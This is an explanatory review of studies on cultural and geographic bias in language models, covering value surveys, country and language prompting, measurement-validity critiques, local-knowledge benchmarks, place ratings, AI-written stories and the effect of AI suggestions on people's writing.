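The comparison used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of the world's values named after two political scientists. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two cover which national goals people put first and which qualities they want children to learn. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines the answers into two scores, one for each axis of the map.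 The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being" and asked the ten questions in English. They tried ten wordings of that description on every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test more than one wording. They then placed the models on the map using the same formula as for people.

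All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). Jordan was the farthest country from each of these four, at distances of 4.10 to 5.14. The models' answers consistently favoured self-expression but varied more between traditional and secular values. Few people live in countries like Finland, so these answers don't represent the average person. The study can't separate the possible causes, which include the English prompts, the training data and the developers' own values.

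### Naming a country

Cultural prompting means telling the model which country to answer for. Tao and colleagues repeated the questions with a description such as "an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". The table shows each model's average distance from the countries before and after cultural prompting.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries with a better match |
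|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three newest models, naming the country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. That percentage doesn't show how large the improvement was. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o.

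The effect also depended on how far the model was from a country before the prompt named it. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o had little room to improve on Finland, but 2.43 is a large error, about as far as it had been from the average country when the prompt named none.

How a prompt names the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four newer models 101 survey questions, covering 13 countries in seven languages. They measured the gap between each answer and the survey on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed the gap compared with a plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the gap widened.

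| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Kenya" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming a country worked about equally well. Even so, GPT-5.4's gap only fell from 0.343 to 0.270. It couldn't have reached zero, because the model chose one answer while people in each country gave a range of answers. The predictions were best on religion and poor on trust in institutions. Naming Britain, Canada or the United States helped little, and asking for a prediction made Qwen's answers slightly worse for all three countries,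 much as naming Finland had made GPT-4o's worse.

Testing whether a model can predict a population's values is also different from testing which values its default answers reflect. A model can predict that most Jordanians are religious and still give secular advice to a Jordanian who doesn't mention where they live.

### Comparing the range of opinions

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the whole range of answers instead of averages. They combined questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center into GlobalOpinionQA, then compared the probability a version of Claude assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers most resembled opinion in the United States and similar countries. Naming another country in the prompt changed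 the answers, but Wedgwood and colleagues note that the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes.

AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, point out that the 2023 study's measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that merely agrees scores no better than one that strongly disagrees. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used a measure that takes the order into account:

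alignment = 1 − W / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. With four options, the model that merely agrees now scores 0.67 and the one that strongly disagrees scores 0.

Liu and colleagues had eight models estimate what percentage of people would choose each option in 144 questions, then compared the estimates with survey results from 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, aligned best with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and worst with Egypt (0.786). It was not especially close to China.

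A model can score highly on a country simply because that country's opinions are close to the world average. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all the countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as that average did, but it matched Chile less well than the average did. By this standard, the model was too close to some rich countries and not close enough to most others.

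### Why speaking the language isn't enough

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether language models answer more like Egyptians when they respond in Arabic rather than English. They gave four models 30 survey questions in both languages. They matched each of 303 Egyptian survey respondents with an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status, and had each model answer in the role of each person.

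With partial credit for near misses, GPT-3.5 scored 65% for the Americans and 49% for the Egyptians. Asking in Arabic raised its score for the Egyptians by only 3 points, and lowered the score of LLaMA-2, which was trained mostly on English, by about as much. The team left out questions to which a matched pair gave the same answer. The scores therefore show which country's respondents a model matched better when their answers differed, but understate how often it matched them overall.

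Evidence is mixed on whether asking questions in a country's language brings a model's answers closer to opinion there. Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish didn't bring answers closer to those countries' opinions, and Wedgwood and colleagues found little benefit from language alone. But Liu and colleagues found that using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. They chose countries where the survey used a single language, which makes a clear effect more likely. On questions about China, switching to Chinese raised the average score from 0.812 to 0.837, about as much as naming China in an English prompt did. Using Chinese and naming China together raised it to 0.859.

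Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that are better at a language also fit its speakers' values better. They told three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country. Among the Gemma models, those that were better at a language also fitted its speakers' values better, in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and in Dutch the better models fitted worse. Five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones when answering in Dutch, but none matched American values better than Portuguese speakers' values when answering in Portuguese.

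A possible reason is that language skill helps only up to a point, after which other parts of training matter more. The OpenAI models may already have passed that point, though three models per company are too few to test the idea. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that a model's consistency when asked about the same topic again predicted its cultural fit better than its language skill did. This is partly a statistical effect, since random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything else. If two rounds of answers correlate at 0.25, neither can be expected to correlate with a country's opinions above 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

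### How much depends on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the most serious criticism of all this work in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They argue that survey results can reflect how researchers ask the questions as much as anything in the model. They tested three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

The first assumption is stability, meaning that trivial changes to a question shouldn't change the result. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the options, and asked for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, a shift of one standard deviation on the God question, from 3 to 6, would change the model's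 nearest country from A to B.

The same study also tested stability in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the letters. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted preferences between long-term and short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' assigned role and the number of points on the rating scale also affected the results for several values, though attitudes to hierarchy barely changed. Having to give reasons might change a person's rating too, so the effect of reversing the options is stronger evidence. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but the study didn't measure how much reversing them would affect people's answers.

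The second assumption, extrapolation, is that a model that resembles a country on some issues will resemble it on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question survey for 65 countries. The survey measures the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then by every smaller selection, and compared the groups. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance.

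The same was true of the human data, so this result points to a problem with short surveys more than a fault in the models. Each model also answered for a different fifth of the countries, which mixes differences between models with differences between countries. The problem with short surveys still applies to Tao's study, since a model whose answers resemble Finland's on ten questions may not resemble them on other questions.

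The third assumption, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. The models answered the 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries, using a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues. On average, their answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A second prompt, which software had optimised with examples of real answers, reduced this to 1.94. Even with that prompt, people in another of the 15 countries were on average a better guide to a country's answers than a model was.

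Some of that distance probably comes from comparing a model's single choice with a national average, which usually falls between the options. The result is compatible with Tao's, because naming a country can bring a model closer to that country and still leave it farther away than that country's neighbours are.

Khan and colleagues showed that a model's apparent bias can depend on whether it is allowed a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in two countries, and reported that it values human lives differently by nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared. A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, since the model may only have learned that neutrality is polite, and real decisions such as hiring often have no neutral option.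 But a study that reported only the forced choices would omit the fact that GPT-4o chose neutrality when it could.

A study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, described in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), also supports the criticism. Models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too, whereas people who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite.

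### Replies and improved methods

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run cultural surveys of models publish their plans in advance and have others look for ways the results fail. They don't conclude that such surveys are worthless. Later studies have mostly measured how unstable the results are and looked for conclusions that hold despite the instability.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao's study with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese ones. They asked each question with different random seeds and in 30 wordings, then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

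ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

If a model's answers vary by 0.3 between repeats and 0.9 between wordings, and the models differ from each other by 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions.

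This ratio is a strict test of whether one model differs from another, but not of whether a model differs from a country. If every model gave roughly Swedish answers, the differences between models would be tiny and the ratio would be high, even though all their answers would be far from Jordan's.

The Western lean held up. Ten of the twelve models, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map, and the other two refused too many questions to be placed. Exact positions were much less reliable. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved Mistral-7B, the worst case, by up to 2.4 units. That shift is far larger than the 0.20 units between GPT-4o and Finland, but much smaller than the 4.10 between GPT-4o and Jordan. Claims that a model "is closest to Finland" therefore deserve little trust, but the distance from Jordan is harder to dismiss as noise.

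Liu and colleagues partly address the concern about stability. When they shuffled the options, each model's scores for the 66 countries still correlated at 0.966 or more with the original scores. This correlation shows how far a model still matches the same countries best, while Khan and colleagues measured changes in the answers themselves. Both results can hold if the answers shift in ways that affect most countries' scores similarly. Having the model estimate percentages may also give steadier results than making it pick one option.

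Didenko and colleagues replaced survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable choices, and tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models made the secular or freedom-minded choice 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting for a user. The models' ranking changed less between the two roles, especially at the top and bottom, though some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

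In at least 129 of the scenarios, the secular or freedom-minded choice came second, and the main test never swapped the order. A model that tended to pick the second option regardless of content would therefore look more liberal than it is. Nobody has given the scenarios to people either, so the scores can be used to compare models with each other but not with countries.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations, the numbers inside it, instead of giving it a questionnaire. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that countries with similar representations also tended to have similar survey answers, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 across 43 countries. Geographical distance alone gave a correlation of 0.25, so part of the pattern may reflect information about which countries are neighbours.

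### Disagreement within a country

A country could average 5.5 on a ten-point question about abortion if everyone answers 5 or 6, or if half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. A model that answers 5 would be close to the average in both cases, but in the second its answer would not match any person's.

The Inglehart–Welzel map has this limitation too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's figure that the map's two axes explain 71% of the variation between societies. Tao and colleagues found that they explain only 39% of the variation between individuals' answers. The map is therefore better at showing differences between countries, such as Egypt and Sweden, than differences between people in the same country.

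Durmus and Liu compared ranges of answers, which preserves the disagreement but doesn't show who holds which view. AlKhamissi and colleagues could examine this because they matched each model answer to a real person. Averaged over both countries and all four models, the fit improved with social class and education, and was better for men and older people. A country's average score could therefore rise solely because the answers improved for its educated men.

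*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a country has one shared set of answers, and compares ten countries with low and high ethnic diversity. However, a country with little ethnic diversity can still be divided by class, religion or age.

### The newest models

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested the most recent models in these comparisons: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked the models to estimate answers to the ten map questions for 40 countries, with and without specifying a year, and compared the results with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. When a prompt named a country, the models generally placed it close to its latest surveyed position, though several years behind. They were worse at estimating change over time. They understated how far countries had moved, added movement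 where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a change of direction.

The training data for these models may include published results of the survey, so a good match could partly reflect memorization. A match also shows what the models can say about a named country, not what values their everyday answers express.

None of the studies described here tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and none repeated all three of Khan's tests on models released since early 2025. It is therefore unknown whether newer models answer more consistently when someone reverses the options.

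## Language models tested on local knowledge, places and stories

Unlike a survey question about values, a question about what Ethiopian schoolchildren eat as a snack can be answered incorrectly. Researchers have tested language models on everyday facts like this, on how the models rate places and the people who live there, and on the stories the models write for children of different nationalities.

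### Everyday knowledge

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and adapted each one to 16 countries and regions. They wanted facts that most people in a place know but few write down, such as what families eat at a birthday. Usually five people from each place answered each question, and each person could give up to three answers. A model's answer counted as correct if any of them had given it.

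Sixteen models tested in the local language got an average of 79% of the questions right for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. The Ethiopian score is partly due to the models' weaker Amharic, since they did better on Ethiopia in English. On Spain and China, they did better in the local language than in English. Language can't explain all the gaps, because GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when both sets of questions were in Korean.

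GPT-4 answered many questions about food in West Java with seblak, a famous dish from the region. It often gave South Korean answers to questions about North Korea. It sometimes replied in Turkish to questions about Azerbaijan, and it invented an Azerbaijani basketball star. Reviewers judged 48% of the wrong answers they checked for Ethiopia to be stereotypical.

Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) added 17 more pairs of language and place in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* and ran the test as a competition. The table shows some of the scores for GPT-4.1, their baseline.

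| Place (language) | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Ecuador (Spanish) | 53.2% | 61.2% | 99.2% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |

Multiple-choice tests make models seem to know more about local culture than they do. GPT-4.1 averaged 93% in that format and 60% on short answers. The wrong options are real answers from other countries, so a model can often rule them out. For example, if asked whether Irish children snack on crisps, onigiri, arepas or samosas, a model could choose crisps while knowing almost nothing about Ireland.

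The Singapore results help to separate the effect of language from that of place. GPT-4.1 scored 85% on Singapore in English, 81% in Mandarin, 77% in Malay and 65% in Tamil. In Tamil, it scored only 39% on Sri Lanka. Scores therefore varied by up to 20 points across languages for Singapore, and by 27 points between the two countries in Tamil. Both differences are rough, because different people supplied the accepted answers for each set.

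It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved. The best short-answer entry let GPT-5.2 search a collection of local facts, but its average was the same as GPT-4.1's with a simple prompt. Two entries got every question about China right on the original test. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some newer models had trained on that test, which has been public since 2024, so they based their main results on the new sets. Automatic marking also affects the scores, and one team's Persian score was 18 points higher when people marked the answers instead. Persian words take many forms, which makes them hard to match, so some of the gap between countries may come from the marking.

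Differences between models can also be large. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people scored eight models' open-ended answers to 59 questions about the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for cultural knowledge were about five times those of the next best model.

### When the question names no country

BLEnD's questions name the country they are about. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that people don't add "in Spain" to everything they ask a chatbot, so the test can't show what a model assumes when the user doesn't name a country.

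*The Culture Within* tested three open models' advice on everyday situations, such as whether a host should open a present in front of the guest. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

When the prompt named the country, the models picked the behaviour that fitted local custom from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but their own advice fitted the custom only 58% to 75% of the time. When the prompt stated a false custom for that country, their advice fitted the real one only 16% to 43% of the time. The models may therefore confirm a user's mistaken idea about a country such as Thailand.

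A conversation in Arabic gives the model a clue about the cultural context even if nobody names a country. For *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) took 628 Arabic sentences from Twitter and replaced a name, dish, drink or other item in each with a blank. The context was clearly Arab in 250 of them. In one, for example, the writer boasted about their Arab cooking and ended with "today I made" and a blank. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to Arab and Western items for the blank. The score is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the Western item was more probable.

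For example, two Arab dishes (maqluba and kunafa) and two Western ones (lasagne and pancakes) make four pairs. If the model assigns lasagne a higher probability than both Arab dishes, and pancakes a lower probability than both, the score is 50%.

In a clearly Arab sentence, the score should be close to zero. The 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between about 40% and 65%, much the same as on sentences with no cultural clue. Naous and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western items. But a model that ignored culture would score around 50%, so the result is better evidence that the models failed to use the context. This still matters to users, since some models suggested alcoholic drinks after a mention of Islamic prayer.

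Models trained only on Arabic also scored far above zero, possibly because a lot of Arabic text is about the West. Naous and colleagues trained simple word-sequence models on six Arabic text collections and scored them the same way. The model trained on Wikipedia, which developers often treat as a high-quality source, had the strongest Western lean, while those trained on local news and tweets had the weakest.

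### Noticing a local custom

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models point out a breach of local custom when the user hasn't asked about customs. For each of ten countries, it includes 100 requests in a local language, each with a breach hidden in the details. In some Turkish requests, for instance, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The table shows how often six of the ten leading models tested recognised the breach, and the average for all ten.

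| Model | Ten countries | United States | South Korea | Türkiye | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 90% | 89% | 64% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 88% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 85% | 75% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60% | 84% | 73% | 44% | 41% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 56% | 31% | 19% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | 25% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 50% | 70% | 60% | 39% | 38% |

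Many of the failures weren't due to missing knowledge. On average, the ten models recognised the problem 83% of the time when a short request was mainly about the sensitive act, but only 50% of the time when the same act was one detail in a larger task. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries and their languages, and most of these recognised fewer than 15% of the problems.

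Every request in the test contains a breach, so a model could score well by listing local taboos in every reply, which would annoy users. The test covers only 20 customs per country, with five requests for each. A language model with web search proposed the customs before native speakers chose among them, so the test may leave out customs that are poorly documented online. The country scores also depend on a model's skill in the language as well as its knowledge of the country. For the non-European languages, the models recognised more problems when the requests were in English.

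### How models rate places

In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had five models rate about 2,000 places around the world on various topics, using a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. The prompt gave each place's coordinates, address and nearby landmarks. The best models ranked places quite accurately on factual topics such as rainfall and population density. The models were also asked to rate residents' attractiveness, morality, intelligence, likability and work ethic, for which a fair model would give every place the same rating or refuse to answer.

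The models tended to give lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, which Manvi and colleagues used as a sign of poverty. The rank correlation between intelligence ratings and infant survival was 0.67 for Gemini Pro and 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo. Low ratings were concentrated in Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East. The models' ratings showed little agreement on topics unrelated to geography, such as average body temperature, so the pattern isn't just a side effect of the rating format.

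A correlation shows the order of the ratings but not how far apart they are. Manvi and colleagues therefore combined three quantities:

bias score = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the ratings' average distance from their mean, and a is the share of prompts the model answered. If ρ is 0.5, MAD is 0.8 and a is 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.32. Across the five topics, Gemini Pro averaged 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.10.

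GPT-4 Turbo had a slight bias that its low score doesn't reflect. Its morality ratings were almost constant, and their correlation with infant survival was only 0.10. Manvi and colleagues also calculated average ratings from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible digit before writing one. These averages differed very little between places, but their correlation with infant survival was 0.55.

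The prompt may have made the differences larger, because it told the models to rate each place relative to everywhere else and to give only the rating. All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems.

### What a forced comparison can reveal

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used another method, giving the model 100 neutral prompts that force a choice between regions. Forced choices are good at detecting preferences too small to show in ratings. If a model would rate two towns 5.01 and 5.00 for friendliness, both ratings round to 5.0, but the model may pick the first town every time it has to choose.

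The same sensitivity makes the results easy to misread. A model may choose the first of two towns every time whether it would rate them 9 and 2 or almost equally, so the choices alone can't distinguish a strong prejudice from a trivial difference. Randomly sampling the answers helps a little, because it can show whether the model chooses the first town 55 times out of 100 or 95. But this measures how consistently the model favours one town, not how much higher it would rate it.

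A hundred towns make 4,950 pairs, and counting wins will produce a top and a bottom town even if the model is guessing. Researchers can test for guessing by repeating the comparisons and checking whether the ranking stays the same. They can also swap the order of the names to see whether the model is just choosing the first town listed. A third check is to offer a neutral answer, which removed GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities in the study by Khan and colleagues.

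Forced choices resemble some real decisions. A company that uses a model to choose between two cities for a new office needs one answer, and over repeated decisions a slight but consistent preference could deprive one city of many offices. But the company's prompt would include rents and salaries, and a test that gives only the cities' names can't show whether the preference would persist with that information.

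### Removing the cultural words from a story

A model can set a story in Kenya by writing a Kenyan plot or by adding Kenyan names to a generic plot. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, developed a way to distinguish the two. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for each of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, or 120,625 in total.

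The method can be shown with two invented one-line stories, the first Irish and the second Kenyan:

- Aoife found a purse near the pub and gave it back.
- Wanjiru found a purse near the duka and gave it back.

(A duka is a small shop.) The researchers first scored how closely each word w is tied to each nationality c, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(w, c) = ln[p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] / (−ln p(w, c))

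The score is 0 if the word and the nationality are unrelated and 1 if they only occur together. "Wanjiru" would score high for Kenya, and "purse" close to 0. The researchers then replaced the highest-scoring words with a blank, a few at a time, until a trained classifier could no longer guess a story's nationality.

Finally, they measured how alike the remaining text was. One of their measures divides the number of four-word sequences that two stories share by the number of distinct four-word sequences across the two. Before masking, the Irish and Kenyan stories share 3 of 13, a score of 0.23. With the names and the last word of each location blanked out, the stories are identical and score 1. If Wanjiru's grandmother had instead called the neighbours together to find the owner, the two stories would still differ after masking.

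For GPT-4o mini, the classifier nearly always identified the nationality correctly from the full stories, but it did no better than guessing once researchers masked the 11% of words most closely tied to each nationality. For the other models, this took masking between 9% and 17% of words. Masking these words also made the remaining text more alike across nationalities, and did so more than masking random words. Every nationality's stories included the phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a name that suited the nationality.

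The similarity scores are small because two stories rarely share exact wording, so they are more informative when compared with the score for stories of the same nationality. For GPT-4o mini, masking raised the average score between nationalities from 0.016 to 0.021, while stories for the same nationality scored 0.025 after masking. Stories for different nationalities were 83% as alike as stories for the same one.

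This is good evidence of shared wording but weaker evidence of shared plots. Two stories can tell the same plot in different words, or open with the same stock phrases and then have different plots. Masking may also remove part of a plot. If a Ghanaian story were about a naming ceremony, "naming" might count as a Ghanaian word and be masked.

### Stereotypes in stories

Bhatt and colleagues checked the masked words against SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes that people have rated for offensiveness from −1 (not offensive) to 5. They found matches for 61 of 156 countries. On average, the matching words were offensive for 19 of these countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, and neutral or inoffensive for the other 42.

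The result for the 19 countries should be read with caution because very few words matched known stereotypes. Australia had the highest share in GPT-4o mini's stories, and even there under 2% of the masked words matched. That model's ten highest offensiveness scores, which include Serbia and Poland as well as Tunisia and Syria, are all multiples of one third. A single word rated by three people would produce such a score, so a country's place on the list may depend on one word.

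Naous and colleagues found a clearer pattern by changing only the character's name. In Arabic stories, the models used "poor" more often for characters with Arab names and "wealthy" more often for those with Western names. Many of the Arab characters were "born into a poor and modest family". The researchers counted adjectives, so their comparison doesn't show whether the characters' lives turned out differently.

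### What residents consider important

*Cultural Authenticity* (Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what models emphasise about nine countries with what people there think matters most. In an earlier survey, residents had described the most important parts of their culture in their own words. The team used Gemini to sort the answers into 11 categories, such as food, architecture and religious rituals. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku produce 425 descriptions of each country and sorted those the same way.

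On average, 45% of the labels for residents' answers were for architecture and physical spaces, 14% for customs and 7% for food. The emphasis in the models' answers was spread much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude tended to match residents' emphasis less closely for countries that differ more from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend.

Van Liemt and colleagues describe the models' view as a "tourist gaze" that misses deeper social priorities. Their figures don't support this well, since residents themselves mentioned buildings far more often than values (7%). The way answers were sorted into categories may partly explain this result. One Indian respondent named a temple to the god Ram and the birthplace of Krishna, and the answer was labelled architecture, although the person may well have been thinking of religion.

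The models' even spread also comes partly from the method, which recorded only whether a description mentioned a category. A long description that mentions every category once will look perfectly balanced, but a five-word survey answer is too short to mention them all.

The three models' errors correlated with each other at about 0.97, which van Liemt and colleagues attribute to a bias in how developers train models. But each error is the model's figure minus the residents' figure, which is the same for all three models. If all three spread their attention evenly, they would fall short of the residents' figure for architecture by about the same amount, and their errors would match closely whatever the cause.

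Some of the questions put to the models came from *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Qadri, Davani and colleagues. Erasure is difficult to detect with categories this broad, because a description of India that covers food, festivals and customs could include every category and still leave out Dalits. The masked stories suggest another possible form of erasure, in which a story includes a country's names and foods but not its ways of telling stories.

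### Text and images compared

When the prompt names no country, language models lean towards the customs of English-speaking countries, and image generators tend to draw Western-looking houses and kitchens. When the prompt names a place, both often rely on a few features, such as the dish seblak for West Java or sombreros for Mexico. Both also confuse neighbouring places, such as North and South Korea in text or Switzerland and Bavaria in pictures.

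A country can also be stereotyped often without the stereotypes being especially offensive. The United States and Australia had the highest shares of stereotyped words in GPT-4o mini's stories, but the offensive words were mostly about poorer countries. Swiss evaluators likewise took less offence at stereotyped pictures of their country than Ugandans did at pictures of theirs.

Language models and image models are most alike in how they adapt something to a country. The stories in Bhatt's study kept much of their wording and changed the names, while the image editors tested by Seo and colleagues often added a few props and left the clothes and buildings unchanged. These similarities aren't fully independent evidence, because when a language model revises an image prompt, a cliché in the picture may have come from the revised text.

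The evidence doesn't show whether the bias is worse in text or in images. A score of 60% on questions about Ireland can't be compared on a common scale with a rating of 3.5 out of 5 for a picture of a kitchen, and the studies used different countries, subjects and models. The two formats also allow different mistakes. A picture of a wedding has to show the clothes, which a story can leave undescribed. A chatbot can also say that customs vary by region, which is hard to show in a single picture.

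A fair comparison of language models and image systems would need to test both on the same subjects and countries, with the same local people judging a written description and a picture of each subject. The image system would also have to generate its pictures from the unrevised prompt.

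## Effects on the people who use or see the outputs

Researchers know much less about how biased outputs affect people than about the outputs themselves. The evidence consists of a few experiments, some interviews, and reports on how organisations use AI images, and it is strongest for effects on writing style.

### Writing with AI suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. One was about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure and one about a favourite festival. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 participants to write with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and the other 53 wrote without suggestions. Because the assignment was random, differences between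 the two groups are probably due to the suggestions.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |

Indians saved slightly more time, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more, based on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. On this measure, someone who accepts three suggestions scores twice as high as someone who writes equally fast but accepts six. The measure also uses total speed rather than the increase due to AI, which favours the Americans because they were faster to begin with.

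The evidence that Indians had to work harder is weak too. They changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report this gap as highly significant, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same data, and with enough resamples almost any gap would look significant. The percentages varied by 4 to 5 points from one resample to the next, so a 4-point gap is little evidence of a real difference.

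The evidence for a change in style is stronger. Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country, which accounts for part of the increase. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared each group's writing with AI to the other group's writing without it. Using AI moved the Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unaided style, and the Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations towards the Indians'. The difference may be partly because the Indians accepted more suggestions.

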